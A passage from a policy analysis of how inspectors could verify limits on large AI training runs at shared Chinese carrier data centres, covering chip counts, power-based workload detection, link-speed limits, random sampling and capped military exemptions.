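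More dangerous weapons get stricter inspections, but the average difference is only about 14 points. Wan and colleagues think politics explains more. The American and Soviet governments had equal reason and equal ability to demand a lot from each other, and the United States and China may be close enough in AI for the same to apply. But the three highest-scoring treaties all limited missiles and sent inspectors to military sites, so the best-scoring agreements are a poor precedent for a civilian-only inspection, with the partial exception of the Iran deal.

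For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and agreed triggers to be more feasible than deep access to systems or training data. The record of challenge inspections suggests that the choice of trigger matters. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) found that international bodies carry out nine of the database's 13 challenge procedures but run only 21% of all its mechanisms. States seem to want a neutral body to carry out the most hostile inspections, but this doesn't help if no state dares to request one.

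Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. For example, a hall drawing far more power than its declared accelerators need could trigger one. This would require continuous monitoring, which international inspectorates already use eight or nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. It would also raise the same secrecy problem as access to the Pengcheng platform.

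The database also includes an arrangement that kept inspectors outside the site. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Accelerators also travel by truck, so a team at the gate of a shared data centre could count the servers going in and out without seeing any computing jobs.

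Strider and SCSP counted 106 Chinese-owned AI data centres in operation in 2025. Putting thirty inspectors at each would take 3,180 people, while the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors for the whole world. Cameras and seals could replace most of the 3,180 if both governments trusted the equipment.

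## Measurements that check computing work without reading it

An inspector who has counted the accelerators in a data hall still doesn't know what they are computing. She could find out by reading the code, but that would expose the customer's models and data to a foreign government. Researchers have therefore proposed measuring quantities that depend on the work but don't include the code, models or data, such as the power the chips draw and the volume of data passing between them. Most of these methods work best in a building that holds only AI accelerators and has no military tenants, and a carrier's data centre may meet neither condition.

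| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count, seal and film the chips | How many accelerators there are and whether anyone moves them | Everything they compute | Possible almost at once |
| Compare the building with its plans | Whether it has space, power or cooling for undeclared machines | The contents of closed rooms | Ordinary surveying, given access |
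| Measure the power supply | Whether chips are training a model, running one or doing other work | Code, data and customer | Tests on real chips and a simulated data centre |
| Slow the links between groups of chips | That the groups can't combine for a large run | Code, data and customer | Calculated, mostly for existing equipment |
| Record traffic and re-run a sample | Whether a declared job really ran | In principle, everything except the answer | Proposed, and needs a cluster that both sides trust |

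### Counting chips and looking for hidden rooms

Inspectors count the chips by taking the operator's list of accelerators and checking the identifiers on a random selection. They then seal the servers and install their own cameras, which show whether anyone adds, removes or swaps a chip. MIRI thinks governments could do this almost immediately, because it requires access but no new technology.

The identifiers are the weak point. Anyone can copy a serial number. Some accelerators also contain a secret cryptographic key that proves the chip's identity, but a state might be able to extract it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the American research institute RAND, lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with relying on features built into the chip. In China's newer data centres, American inspectors would have to trust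 identifiers made by Huawei or Alibaba, and Chinese inspectors in America would have to trust Nvidia's.

One solution is to seal each accelerator in a box with a small monitoring computer that both governments have vetted. Opening the box would destroy the accelerator. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the paper by Scher and Thiergart, estimates that this would take one to three years to develop.

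Inspectors can look for undeclared machines by comparing the building with its plans. If the outer walls enclose 6,000 square metres and the rooms on the plan add up to 5,000, they can ask about the rest. They can also compare the electricity the declared chips should use with what the building draws. At 1.5 kilowatts each, 2,000 accelerators should draw about 3 megawatts, so a hall that draws 4 megawatts is also powering something else.

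A limit based on electricity soon goes out of date. Scher and Thiergart put the growth in computing per watt at about 1.6 times a year. At present, a 300-kilowatt supply limits a closed hall to about 200 accelerators, or 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP a year. After three years of growth at that rate, the same supply would support:

(2.5 × 10^24) × 1.6^3 ≈ 10^25 FLOP a year

The hall could then finish a forbidden run in a year without any new cables. Chinese chips may improve at a different rate, but an agreement would still have to regularly lower the permitted power.

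### What a power cable gives away

Training leaves a pattern in a chip's power draw because it repeats the same steps. The chip runs the model on some data, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power. Inference, which means running a finished model, involves only the first step.

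In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open models and 25 non-AI tasks, then trained software to sort the recordings into AI training, inference and non-AI work. The software was right 97% of the time on models not used to train it.

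They then disguised training in four ways. When the detection software was trained on three of the disguises and tested on the fourth, it caught most of them at least 99% of the time, but the hardest one only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a test for the update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need more time or chips.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings the chip reports about itself. They tested 152 workloads, 59 of them disguised training, on nine types of chip. Accuracy was about 98% overall, but detection fell to 43% against the hardest disguise. The readings are easy to collect because nobody has to install a probe. However, the operator controls the software that reports them and could replay an old recording, so they would be little use against a state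 determined to cheat.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested software that learned the patterns of the work an operator had declared and raised an alarm at anything else. In a day of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 bursts of training that he had hidden within declared work, typically in three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

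This works only if inspectors first record each type of declared work while they are sure that nothing else is running. If the operator hides some training in those recordings, the monitor can miss later training without showing a fault. Kimpson therefore recommends testing the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

The method would be much harder to use in a carrier's rented halls. Kimpson's chip ran one small model, but customers who rent by the hour can run almost anything, so inspectors would need a recording of each type of work. False alarms would also be a problem, because a hall of 2,000 accelerators would produce about 227 an hour if each gave one every 8.8 hours.

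### From one chip to a whole building

A single meter on the building's power supply would be far cheaper than a probe on every chip. It could work because the chips in a large training run compute together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested this in simulation. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, they could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best of the eight disguises they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day they still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to reach the same result.

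The simulated building suits the method because one job took 90% of the peak AI power and eight small jobs shared the rest. A hall that dozens of customers rent by the hour may have no dominant job. Other work with a regular rhythm can also trigger the detector. Many customers in such a hall would be training small models legally, so finding training there would not be evidence of a violation.

For those halls, total energy is a more useful measurement. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the 6.9 million accelerator-hours in a run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 10 gigawatt-hours. An ordinary electricity meter could show whether a hall had used that much, though not whether a single job had used it all.

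None of these four studies took measurements in a working data centre with many customers, and none tested a Chinese accelerator. The three that used real chips used Nvidia's. One of Kimpson's tests came closest to a shared machine, with hidden training and declared work running side by side on the same chip. It is therefore too early to apply these accuracy figures to a China Telecom hall full of Ascend chips.

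### Why the neighbours matter

Scher and Thiergart advise keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, where inspectors might learn secrets. They also advise against putting these centres in the same place as other heavy computing, which makes readings of the building's power harder to interpret. For an agreement that covers China's carriers, this advice may matter more than any of the accuracy figures.

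The hypothetical six-hall data centre could fail on both counts. Suppose the bank in the first hall and the video platform in the second draw 10 megawatts between them, and their demand varies by 5% during the day. That variation is 500 kilowatts, enough to power more than 330 accelerators. A closed hall with 200 accelerators could start or stop work without causing an unusual reading at the front gate.

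Separate meters could solve much of the first problem. A carrier that bills tenants for electricity may already measure each hall or rack, and inspectors could put their own meters on the same cables. They would also have to check the batteries and backup generators, since power from those could bypass a meter. This would be disruptive, but less so than moving the bank.

Meters don't solve the second problem, because inspectors still need to examine the sixth hall's walls, and perhaps go inside, to confirm that no other cable enters it. If the tenant is a PLA institute, China must accept that risk or move the institute. Enforcement is also harder at a shared site, because cutting the power, a simple way to stop a forbidden run, might also shut down the bank.

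Many of the carriers' sites probably fail the first condition, because the carriers rent space for ordinary servers as well as accelerators. Nobody outside China knows how many fail the second, since public records don't identify the halls that have PLA tenants.

### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could make a large training run impractical instead of trying to detect it. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing accelerators into groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. This would hinder training more than inference, because training moves far more data between groups.

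Their example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights made by the American company Meta. In ordinary large-scale training, each group works on different data, and after every step the groups share a correction for each weight. At two bytes per correction, each group sends 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds:

810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB per second

A group that only runs the model needs about 85 kilobytes per second to receive and send text. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much capacity.

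A cheat could compress the corrections and share them less often, which Scher and Thiergart assume could reduce the traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. They set the limit about 100 times lower, at 125 kilobytes (one megabit) per second, so a run that relied on these links would take roughly 100 times as long. A single group could still train alone, but at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip it would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

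Inspectors can check the limit by looking at the switches and cables, and can use cameras to watch for changes afterwards, without knowing anything about the customer or the code. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in less than two years, but they present a worked calculation, not a trial. They based the group size on H100s, so negotiators would have to recalculate it for each Chinese chip.

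The limit would also inconvenience operators. Loading the Llama model over such a slow link would take about 75 days, so they would need a fast connection for short periods, perhaps every 48 hours. One megabit per second would not carry even one good high-definition video stream, so if the sixth hall does process footage from a city's traffic cameras, it could barely continue. The fourth and fifth halls rent out large clusters, including for training, and the limit would end much of that business.

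A slow link between an exempt hall and the outside would stop the hall from joining a training run elsewhere, but 2,000 accelerators inside could still train a forbidden model together in about 145 days. To prevent that, the limit on link speed would have to apply between groups of accelerators inside the hall, where China least wants inspectors to look.

Changes in how developers build models could weaken both this method and the power tests. A developer might use most of its computing for inference, generating text for a model to learn from. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules.

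### Re-running a sample on a trusted cluster

Re-running part of a job gives the strongest evidence of what the job was. The operator keeps the code, data and settings, and saves copies of the model as training proceeds. Inspectors later choose some short stretches of the run. For each stretch, a separate cluster starts from one saved copy, repeats the computation and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. The cluster reports only whether they match, so the inspectors don't have to read the code. Researchers have worked on versions of this method since at least 2021.

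An operator could also leave a job out of its records. To catch this, inspectors could record the data that passes between chips, or between the cluster and the outside world, and compare it with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture all traffic into and out of a cluster for later checking, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

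Inspectors can then subtract the work they have verified from the site's total computing capacity. A site with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month, slightly more than a run of 10^25 FLOP needs. If inspectors can account for 90% of those hours every month, the remainder would take nearly ten months to add up to a forbidden run.

The accounting is less exact in practice because chips often repeat operations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could try to disguise other work as repetition. Power readings can help, and Kimpson notes that they set a much tighter limit on hidden computing once inspectors can re-run the declared work.

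The trusted cluster is the hardest part, because both governments would have to believe that it gives correct answers and leaks nothing. In China it would probably need several makes of accelerator, because software for one often won't run on another without changes and the results can differ slightly. Scher and Thiergart estimate that re-running would take one to five years to develop.

A hospital might agree to send its code to such a cluster, but the PLA almost certainly would not. Scher and Thiergart suggest that governments may come to guard a model's weights and design as closely as they guard the locations of their nuclear weapons. Re-running the work is therefore much more promising for the five open halls than for the sixth.

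### Size and type, but not user or purpose

Power and bandwidth measurements can reveal the size and type of a job but not who ordered it or why. Gargiulo and Kulp's software can only classify a job as training, inference or non-AI work. An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it also reacted to training whose results he had thrown away.

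A job's subject has little effect on these readings. Scher and Thiergart expect a model answering questions about sport to look very similar to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. By the same reasoning, training a model on hospital scans would probably look like training one of the same size and design to find targets.

Re-running can reveal more, because the trusted cluster holds the code and data. Baker and colleagues list limits on military use among the rules governments might check this way. But someone would first have to write a test for military use, and the code and data may not show who the customer is or what they plan to do.

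For a rule about size, this is mostly an advantage, because inspectors can enforce the rule without learning who the customers are. However, power readings may expose other secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and weights, so a government could reasonably regard a fast probe as a spying device.

An instrument that takes readings less often would presumably reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp's results barely changed when they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, and the meter in the building-level simulation needed only two readings a second. The two governments could agree on the slowest meter that still works and build it so that nobody can speed it up.

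### A few years of serious effort

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report led by Oxford researchers, finds that verifying rules on AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years of serious effort. Its summary table rates such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of work. In one version of the report's plan, states would install simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a data centre, checked by both sides, for running confidential tests.

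The Oxford group deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It supposes that developers can spread training across many sites and that better algorithms will quickly get more from the same chips. It also supposes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may need to cover even this work. The plan therefore allows for a site with a PLA tenant. If the plan worked as well as the group hopes, inspectors could check the sixth hall without learning its secrets, and China would have less reason to exempt it.

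But the forecast depends on governments making that serious effort. They would have to pay for the hardware, let rivals examine it, and install it in their own data centres. Nothing in the talks between the United States and China so far suggests either is ready to do this, so the five years have probably not begun. Even after five years, the group expects only limited verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons.

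Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check compliance, three of them technical: security features inside chips, recordings of network traffic, and physical sensors such as power meters. They are more guarded, and think cheats will probably be able to get round all three until research makes substantial progress. The 2026 experiments are a good start on that research, but they used a single H200, which is very different from 10,000 Alibaba chips serving many customers.

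The other three ways are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, none of which needs new technology. But an employee who told a foreign inspector about the sixth hall could go to prison under Chinese secrecy law. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mainly on chip counts, cameras and electricity meters, and keep any closed hall too small to complete a forbidden run.

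## A worked inspection of a shared carrier data centre

Most instruments available to inspectors measure how much a data centre computes but reveal little about its customers. Whether that is enough depends on what an agreement covers, and negotiators have three main options for its scope.

A civilian-only agreement needs a clear line between civilian and military users, because that line determines where inspectors may go. A state that classifies its own halls can put forbidden work in the ones it labels military. At a carrier's site, a hall's classification may also change whenever a tenant leaves or a PLA unit buys an hour on the shared accelerators.

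Under full coverage, inspectors check every large cluster, so they don't need to know who the customer is, but they have to enter PLA halls. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues for something close to full coverage, with equipment that monitors the computing each country uses to develop military AI. Its case rests partly on the hypothesis that the amount of computing is a better indicator of danger in military AI than in AI generally, but it leaves this hypothesis to future research.

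An agreement with a capped exemption also covers every large cluster, but it lets each state close a small part of its computing to inspectors, up to a set amount of computing power. The inspectors' calculations would be the same whether a PLA institute, the police or nobody used the closed part.

Only the civilian-only agreement depends on knowing who is military. The other two follow a principle from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements. The principle is that wherever there is enough capacity to break the rules, somebody has to control it.

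### How one draft treaty treats sensitive sites

A draft treaty published by four MIRI researchers in November 2025 comes close to full coverage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for any above 10^22. States would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and update the list of its chips every 90 days.

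The draft covers military and intelligence data centres but varies the access inspectors get. Under Article VII, the treaty's technical body must choose its methods according to how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. At a sensitive site, foreign inspectors might get less physical access and follow stricter security rules, while automatic instruments did more of the checking. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues accept that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but argue that somebody must still confirm that these sites aren't doing dangerous AI work. They also admit that different rules for different sites could weaken the treaty if governments thought the rules unfair.

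The draft has no scale of grades, so it is hard to tell what the PLA would have to reveal about its hall. It also grades by cluster, and its definition treats chips in the same building as one cluster. All six halls of the hypothetical data centre could therefore count as one cluster, and the secrets in the sixth hall could reduce inspectors' access to the bank's machines in the first. A shared site would need a separate grade for each hall.

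### Declaring the site and agreeing its perimeter

Suppose that the six-hall data centre has 1,000 racks with 32 accelerators each. The site and its numbers are invented. Each accelerator has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and reaches 40% of it in practice, which gives the 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second assumed earlier. The five open halls have 160 racks each, and a PLA institute rents all 200 racks in the sixth. A real bank would mostly use ordinary servers, but identical racks keep the arithmetic simple. The agreement forbids training runs above 10^25 FLOP and allows a capped exemption.

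China's declaration lists the 25,600 accelerators in the open halls by type, serial number and location, and shows which cables join them. For the sixth hall, it gives only the position of the walls, a list of the cables that cross them and the most power the hall can draw.

The two sides then agree on an outer and an inner perimeter. The outer perimeter follows the fence, where cameras record every vehicle. The inner perimeter follows the walls, floor and ceiling of the sixth hall, so that the exempt area can't spread into the corridor or the battery room. Inspectors never enter the hall, but they check the rooms around it and trace every power and data cable that goes in.

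In the open halls, the carrier may cover screens and customers' names before the visit, but not serial numbers, power cables or the links between racks, because inspectors need to check those. If the video platform in the second hall wants to hide a whole rack, the carrier has to offer another check, such as having a technician film the serial numbers while an inspector watches from outside. If it can't offer one, the rack counts towards the exempt area.

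### Choosing racks at random

Inspectors can't examine the work of 1,000 racks, so they check a random sample. Neither side should control the choice, so each could write down a secret number, and a published procedure could turn their sum into a list of racks.

Suppose first that no hall is exempt. If a site has N racks, k of them run forbidden work and inspectors check n, the chance of missing all k is:

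(N − k)/N × (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) × … and so on, for n terms

With 1,000 racks, 50 of them forbidden and 60 checked:

950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941 ≈ 4%

A quicker approximation is (1 − n/N)^k, which gives 4.5%. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a paper on auditing AI companies, applies it to checking whether a company trained or ran a model as promised. In its example, a customer who checks 1% of 1,000 blocks of work has about a 65% chance of finding a fault if 100 blocks are bad.

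If the 50 forbidden racks were in the sixth hall, inspectors would certainly miss them, even if they checked all of the other 800 racks.

The 4% figure also depends on inspectors always recognising forbidden work when they check it. If they recognised it only 80% of the time, the chance of missing all 50 racks would be about 8%, which is still fairly low. False alarms are a bigger problem. If each check had a 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 60 checks would have a 45% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

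Small violations are much harder to find. If the forbidden work used only ten racks, the inspectors would miss it 54% of the time, and they would have to check about 260 racks to reduce that to 5%. Baker and colleagues warn that it may be hard to tell a small violation from statistical noise by sampling. But ten racks would need about two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

An operator could also stop the forbidden run when the inspectors arrived. To make such a run detectable afterwards, the carrier could record what each rack did each day and deposit a digital fingerprint of the record, which would expose any later change. Inspectors would then choose from past rack-days instead of racks. The site has 90,000 rack-days in a quarter. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 9,000, whether it uses 100 racks for 90 days or all 1,000 for nine. If the run finished within the quarter, it would therefore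 use about a tenth of the rack-days, and 60 random checks would miss it only about 0.2% of the time.

This works only if inspectors can check the records. The PLA would not hand over its own, so inspectors need another way to deal with the sixth hall.

### What 200 closed racks could do

Inspectors can still calculate the most that the sixth hall could compute, by multiplying the number of accelerators by their peak speed, the share of that speed they reach and the time. Over 90 days, this gives:

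(200 × 32) × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is twice the limit and about five times what Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from January 2025. In 18 days, the hall could do as much training as they estimate DeepSeek-R1 needed.

Whether the hall is too big depends heavily on the limit, and the proposals disagree by a factor of 1,000. Four of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a hard limit on the size of a training run. The draft treaty's is 10^24 FLOP, another is 10^25, and the other two are 10^27. To find the largest tolerable exempt area, divide the limit by what one accelerator can do in the period:

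Largest number of accelerators = limit ÷ (peak speed × share reached × time)

| Limit on a training run | Time for the 200 racks to reach it | Largest exempt area, over 90 days | Largest exempt area, over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 4.5 days | 10 racks | 2 racks |
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 days | 100 racks | 24 racks |
| 10^27 FLOP | About 12 years | About 10,000 racks | About 2,500 racks |

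If the limit were 10^27, the whole site would need about two and a half years to break it, so inspectors could leave the PLA's hall alone. But that limit would also allow models far larger than DeepSeek-R1. If the limit were 10^24, the PLA could keep only two racks exempt from inspection, which is close to no exemption. The choice of limit therefore affects the PLA more than anything inspectors do at the site.

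A year is a safer period to assume for a run than 90 days, because a run could continue even if China had to submit a new list of chips every 90 days. But very long runs make little sense while methods are improving quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, so a cheat with a slow cluster may do better to wait. The same trend would create pressure to lower the limit. If negotiators cut it to a third each year to keep up, the PLA's 24 racks would become eight after one year. To slow the trend, the draft treaty would ban some research into better methods, but this ban would be harder to enforce than a limit on racks.

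The 40% is also an assumption. Scher and colleagues assume in their own calculation that a training run uses less precise arithmetic and runs at half the chip's peak speed, which makes an H100 about two and a half times as fast as the accelerators here. At that speed, the figure of 24 racks would have to be cut to ten.

A limit on the number of racks would be easy to evade, because racks can hold very different amounts of computing. China Unicom's standard 2.5-kilowatt rack could power only one or two accelerators, while each dense rack in this example needs 48 kilowatts. The agreement should limit the hall's power supply instead. The 24 racks hold 768 accelerators, which need about 1.15 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each.

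### Adding up the exempt areas

Suppose that China has eight such sites, one in each hub of the East Data West Computing programme, and that each has an exempt area of 24 racks. One exempt area would need just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the national network joined all eight, they could reach it together in 47 days. Even if slow links wasted a third of the work, they would need only about ten weeks.

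An agreement therefore has to add the exempt areas together. Baker and colleagues similarly count chips under one controller as a single cluster, even if the chips are in many places. China bans connecting classified machines to public networks, but a private military line could still join one exempt area to another.

Negotiators could set a national cap and let China divide it up. For a limit of 10^25 over a year, the cap would be 24 racks for the whole country, which the PLA would probably think absurdly small. Negotiators could instead allow each site 24 racks and strictly limit the speed of every data line that leaves an exempt area. Inspectors could check the equipment from outside the hall, although a PLA unit using the hall from another city might find the line too slow.

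The sum should also include any unexplained work in the open halls. Suppose the carrier can explain 90% of the work in its five open halls. The other 10% is equivalent to 2,560 accelerators running full-time, more than three times the number in the 24 closed racks. Together, the closed racks and this unexplained capacity could reach 10^25 FLOP in 87 days. Keeping better records for the bank and the start-up might therefore do more to make the site safer than shrinking the exempt area would.

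China could also hide accelerators somewhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders can find most data centres with 10,000 H100s or more if nobody is deliberately concealing them, but that below that size they soon become hard to tell from ordinary buildings. They rely largely on one study of satellite images, whose software missed only sites below 10 megawatts. They can't rule out that active concealment could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

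A cap on the exempt area is still worth having, even though a building elsewhere could hide thousands of racks. The operator would have to keep that building secret, while an exempt hall has power, cooling and a legal excuse for keeping inspectors out. The risk of a hidden building does support a somewhat larger exempt area, since it makes the difference between 24 racks and 50 hardly worth fighting over.

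### A dispute over the meter

Suppose the PLA institute accepts a limit of 24 racks and moves the rest of its machines to a declared army site. Inspectors clamp a sealed meter around the hall's power cable, outside the wall. One week the meter records 1.6 megawatts, which is above the cap of 1.15.

The extra power could run 300 more accelerators, but it could also run ordinary servers or a faulty cooling system. A faster meter might help, but with the kind that Kimpson and colleagues tested, inspectors could mistake an ordinary military simulation for model training if its power use had a similar rhythm. China would also dislike such a meter because it could reveal when the PLA was training a model. A reasonable compromise would be to report only total energy use and keep the fast readings in a sealed box that could be opened only if both sides agreed.

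Under the draft treaty, the United States would first notify China of its concern. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. If the explanation wasn't good enough, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection, and China would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. Meanwhile, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, which would catch an engineer carrying out a disk.

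The process takes about six days if nobody delays it. In that time, the original 200 racks could do 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the draft treaty allows in a whole run. The 24 racks could do about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Even with the extra 300 accelerators, the hall would remain far below either limit. The most useful feature of a small exempt area may be the time it gives diplomats to negotiate.

However, a challenge inspection needs the approval of the treaty's executive council, which decides by consensus and initially has two members, the United States and China. China could therefore block an inspection of its own hall. Another remedy in the draft treaty is to switch off any hardware that inspectors can't verify. The agreement could make this automatic for the sixth hall. If China hadn't explained the reading after five days, the carrier would reduce the hall's supply to 1.15 megawatts while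 the argument continued. Nobody would have to enter the hall, and the PLA would keep its permitted machines running.

### Spies and reassigned halls

Good design can weaken two of the main objections to this kind of inspection. One is that the inspectors will be spies. The draft treaty requires both sides to approve the members of a challenge team, but it also requires the technical body to pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. The inspectors' nationality therefore hardly matters, because Washington would receive their findings anyway.

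At a site with a PLA tenant, the technical body should pass on much less. It could report only whether the sixth hall's power stayed under the cap. It should also delete old readings because, as Daley points out, a government has to worry about what future AI systems could infer from stored data. Researchers have measured how much information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley stresses that these measurements don't show a whole inspection system can keep secrets from a hostile state.

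Staffing could make the problem worse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that couldn't compete might have to borrow engineers from governments or AI companies, the people a carrier would least want in its halls. Simple instruments that technicians can read would help, but no design can prevent inspectors from learning where the sixth hall is, how thick its walls are and who guards the door.

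The other objection is that China could reassign a hall after the inspectors leave. That would defeat a civilian-only agreement, but under a capped exemption the PLA could take over the bank's hall without breaking any rule, as long as it kept sharing the hall's records. It would probably stop. If a hall's records stop, the agreement should count that hall towards the exempt area from that hour. A hall with 160 racks would exceed the cap immediately, and everyone would know without a visit.

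Inspectors would also need to know whether machines had moved. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection of data centres as relatively established, moderately effective, and invasive only during setup. It gives a higher rating to a method that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers. That method is new, and it suits export controls better than a shared site. It could show that a chip had gone to another country, but not that someone had moved it from the fourth hall to the sixth. To detect that, inspectors would need cameras at the sixth hall's door and seals on the racks in the open halls.

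### War, refusal and unequal burdens

The remaining objections need political decisions. In a war, China could requisition the whole site, and its 32,000 accelerators could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in nine days. The slow links between groups of accelerators would cause some delay while engineers replaced the cables. The draft treaty mentions devices that would let the executive council disable chips remotely, but the council needs China's consent, so these would not stop China from using its own chips.

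A requirement to report any requisition of a declared hall within a day would be more realistic. China might ignore it in a war, but the meters and cameras would probably stop transmitting at the same time, and the United States would learn something from that. Governments would have to decide beforehand how to respond.

The PLA has its own objection, since a Chinese general could reasonably read the list of declared sites as a list of wartime targets. The draft treaty allows military attacks on AI hardware as a last resort against a state that is developing superintelligence, and its commentary notes that hardware in a few known places is easier to disable. An agreement without the clause on attacks would be less alarming, but it would still disclose the sites' locations.

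The PLA might also refuse the cap and the meter. It couldn't avoid the cap by moving its machines to an army base, because a capped exemption covers bases too. If Xi Jinping backed the PLA, negotiators would be left with a civilian-only agreement or a limit high enough that satellites could check it. If he overruled the PLA, the engineering would be fairly simple.

Washington could just as easily refuse. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the American think tank R Street, supports talks but warns against letting them drift towards enforceable limits, out of concern that these would help other countries catch up. Brookings objects to treating the current dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and considers even agreed red lines on cyber operations and military escalation too ambitious for the dialogue's next phase. A power cap on PLA halls is much more ambitious than those red lines.

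Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. China's industry ministry reports 2,185 EFLOPS of AI computing, equivalent to about 2.2 million accelerators of the speed assumed here if the figure is in FP16. The two counts may cover different dates and chips, but outsiders clearly know less about China's computers than about most others, so China would give up more secrecy by making a full declaration.

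An equal cap on exempt areas would affect more computing in the United States than in China. If the Army received a tenth of the planned data centre at Fort Bliss, it would have about 200,000 accelerators, roughly 250 times the cap for a limit of 10^25. The Pentagon would have to open almost all of them to Chinese checks or give them up.

Exempting the same percentage of each country's chips wouldn't avoid this. One per cent of China's 1.12 million would be 11,200 accelerators. If they were as fast as those in the example, they could finish a forbidden run in 26 days, and a country with more chips could do it sooner. The cap therefore has to be a fixed number for each country, and any compensation for the side that loses more would have to come from another part of the deal, such as export controls on chips.
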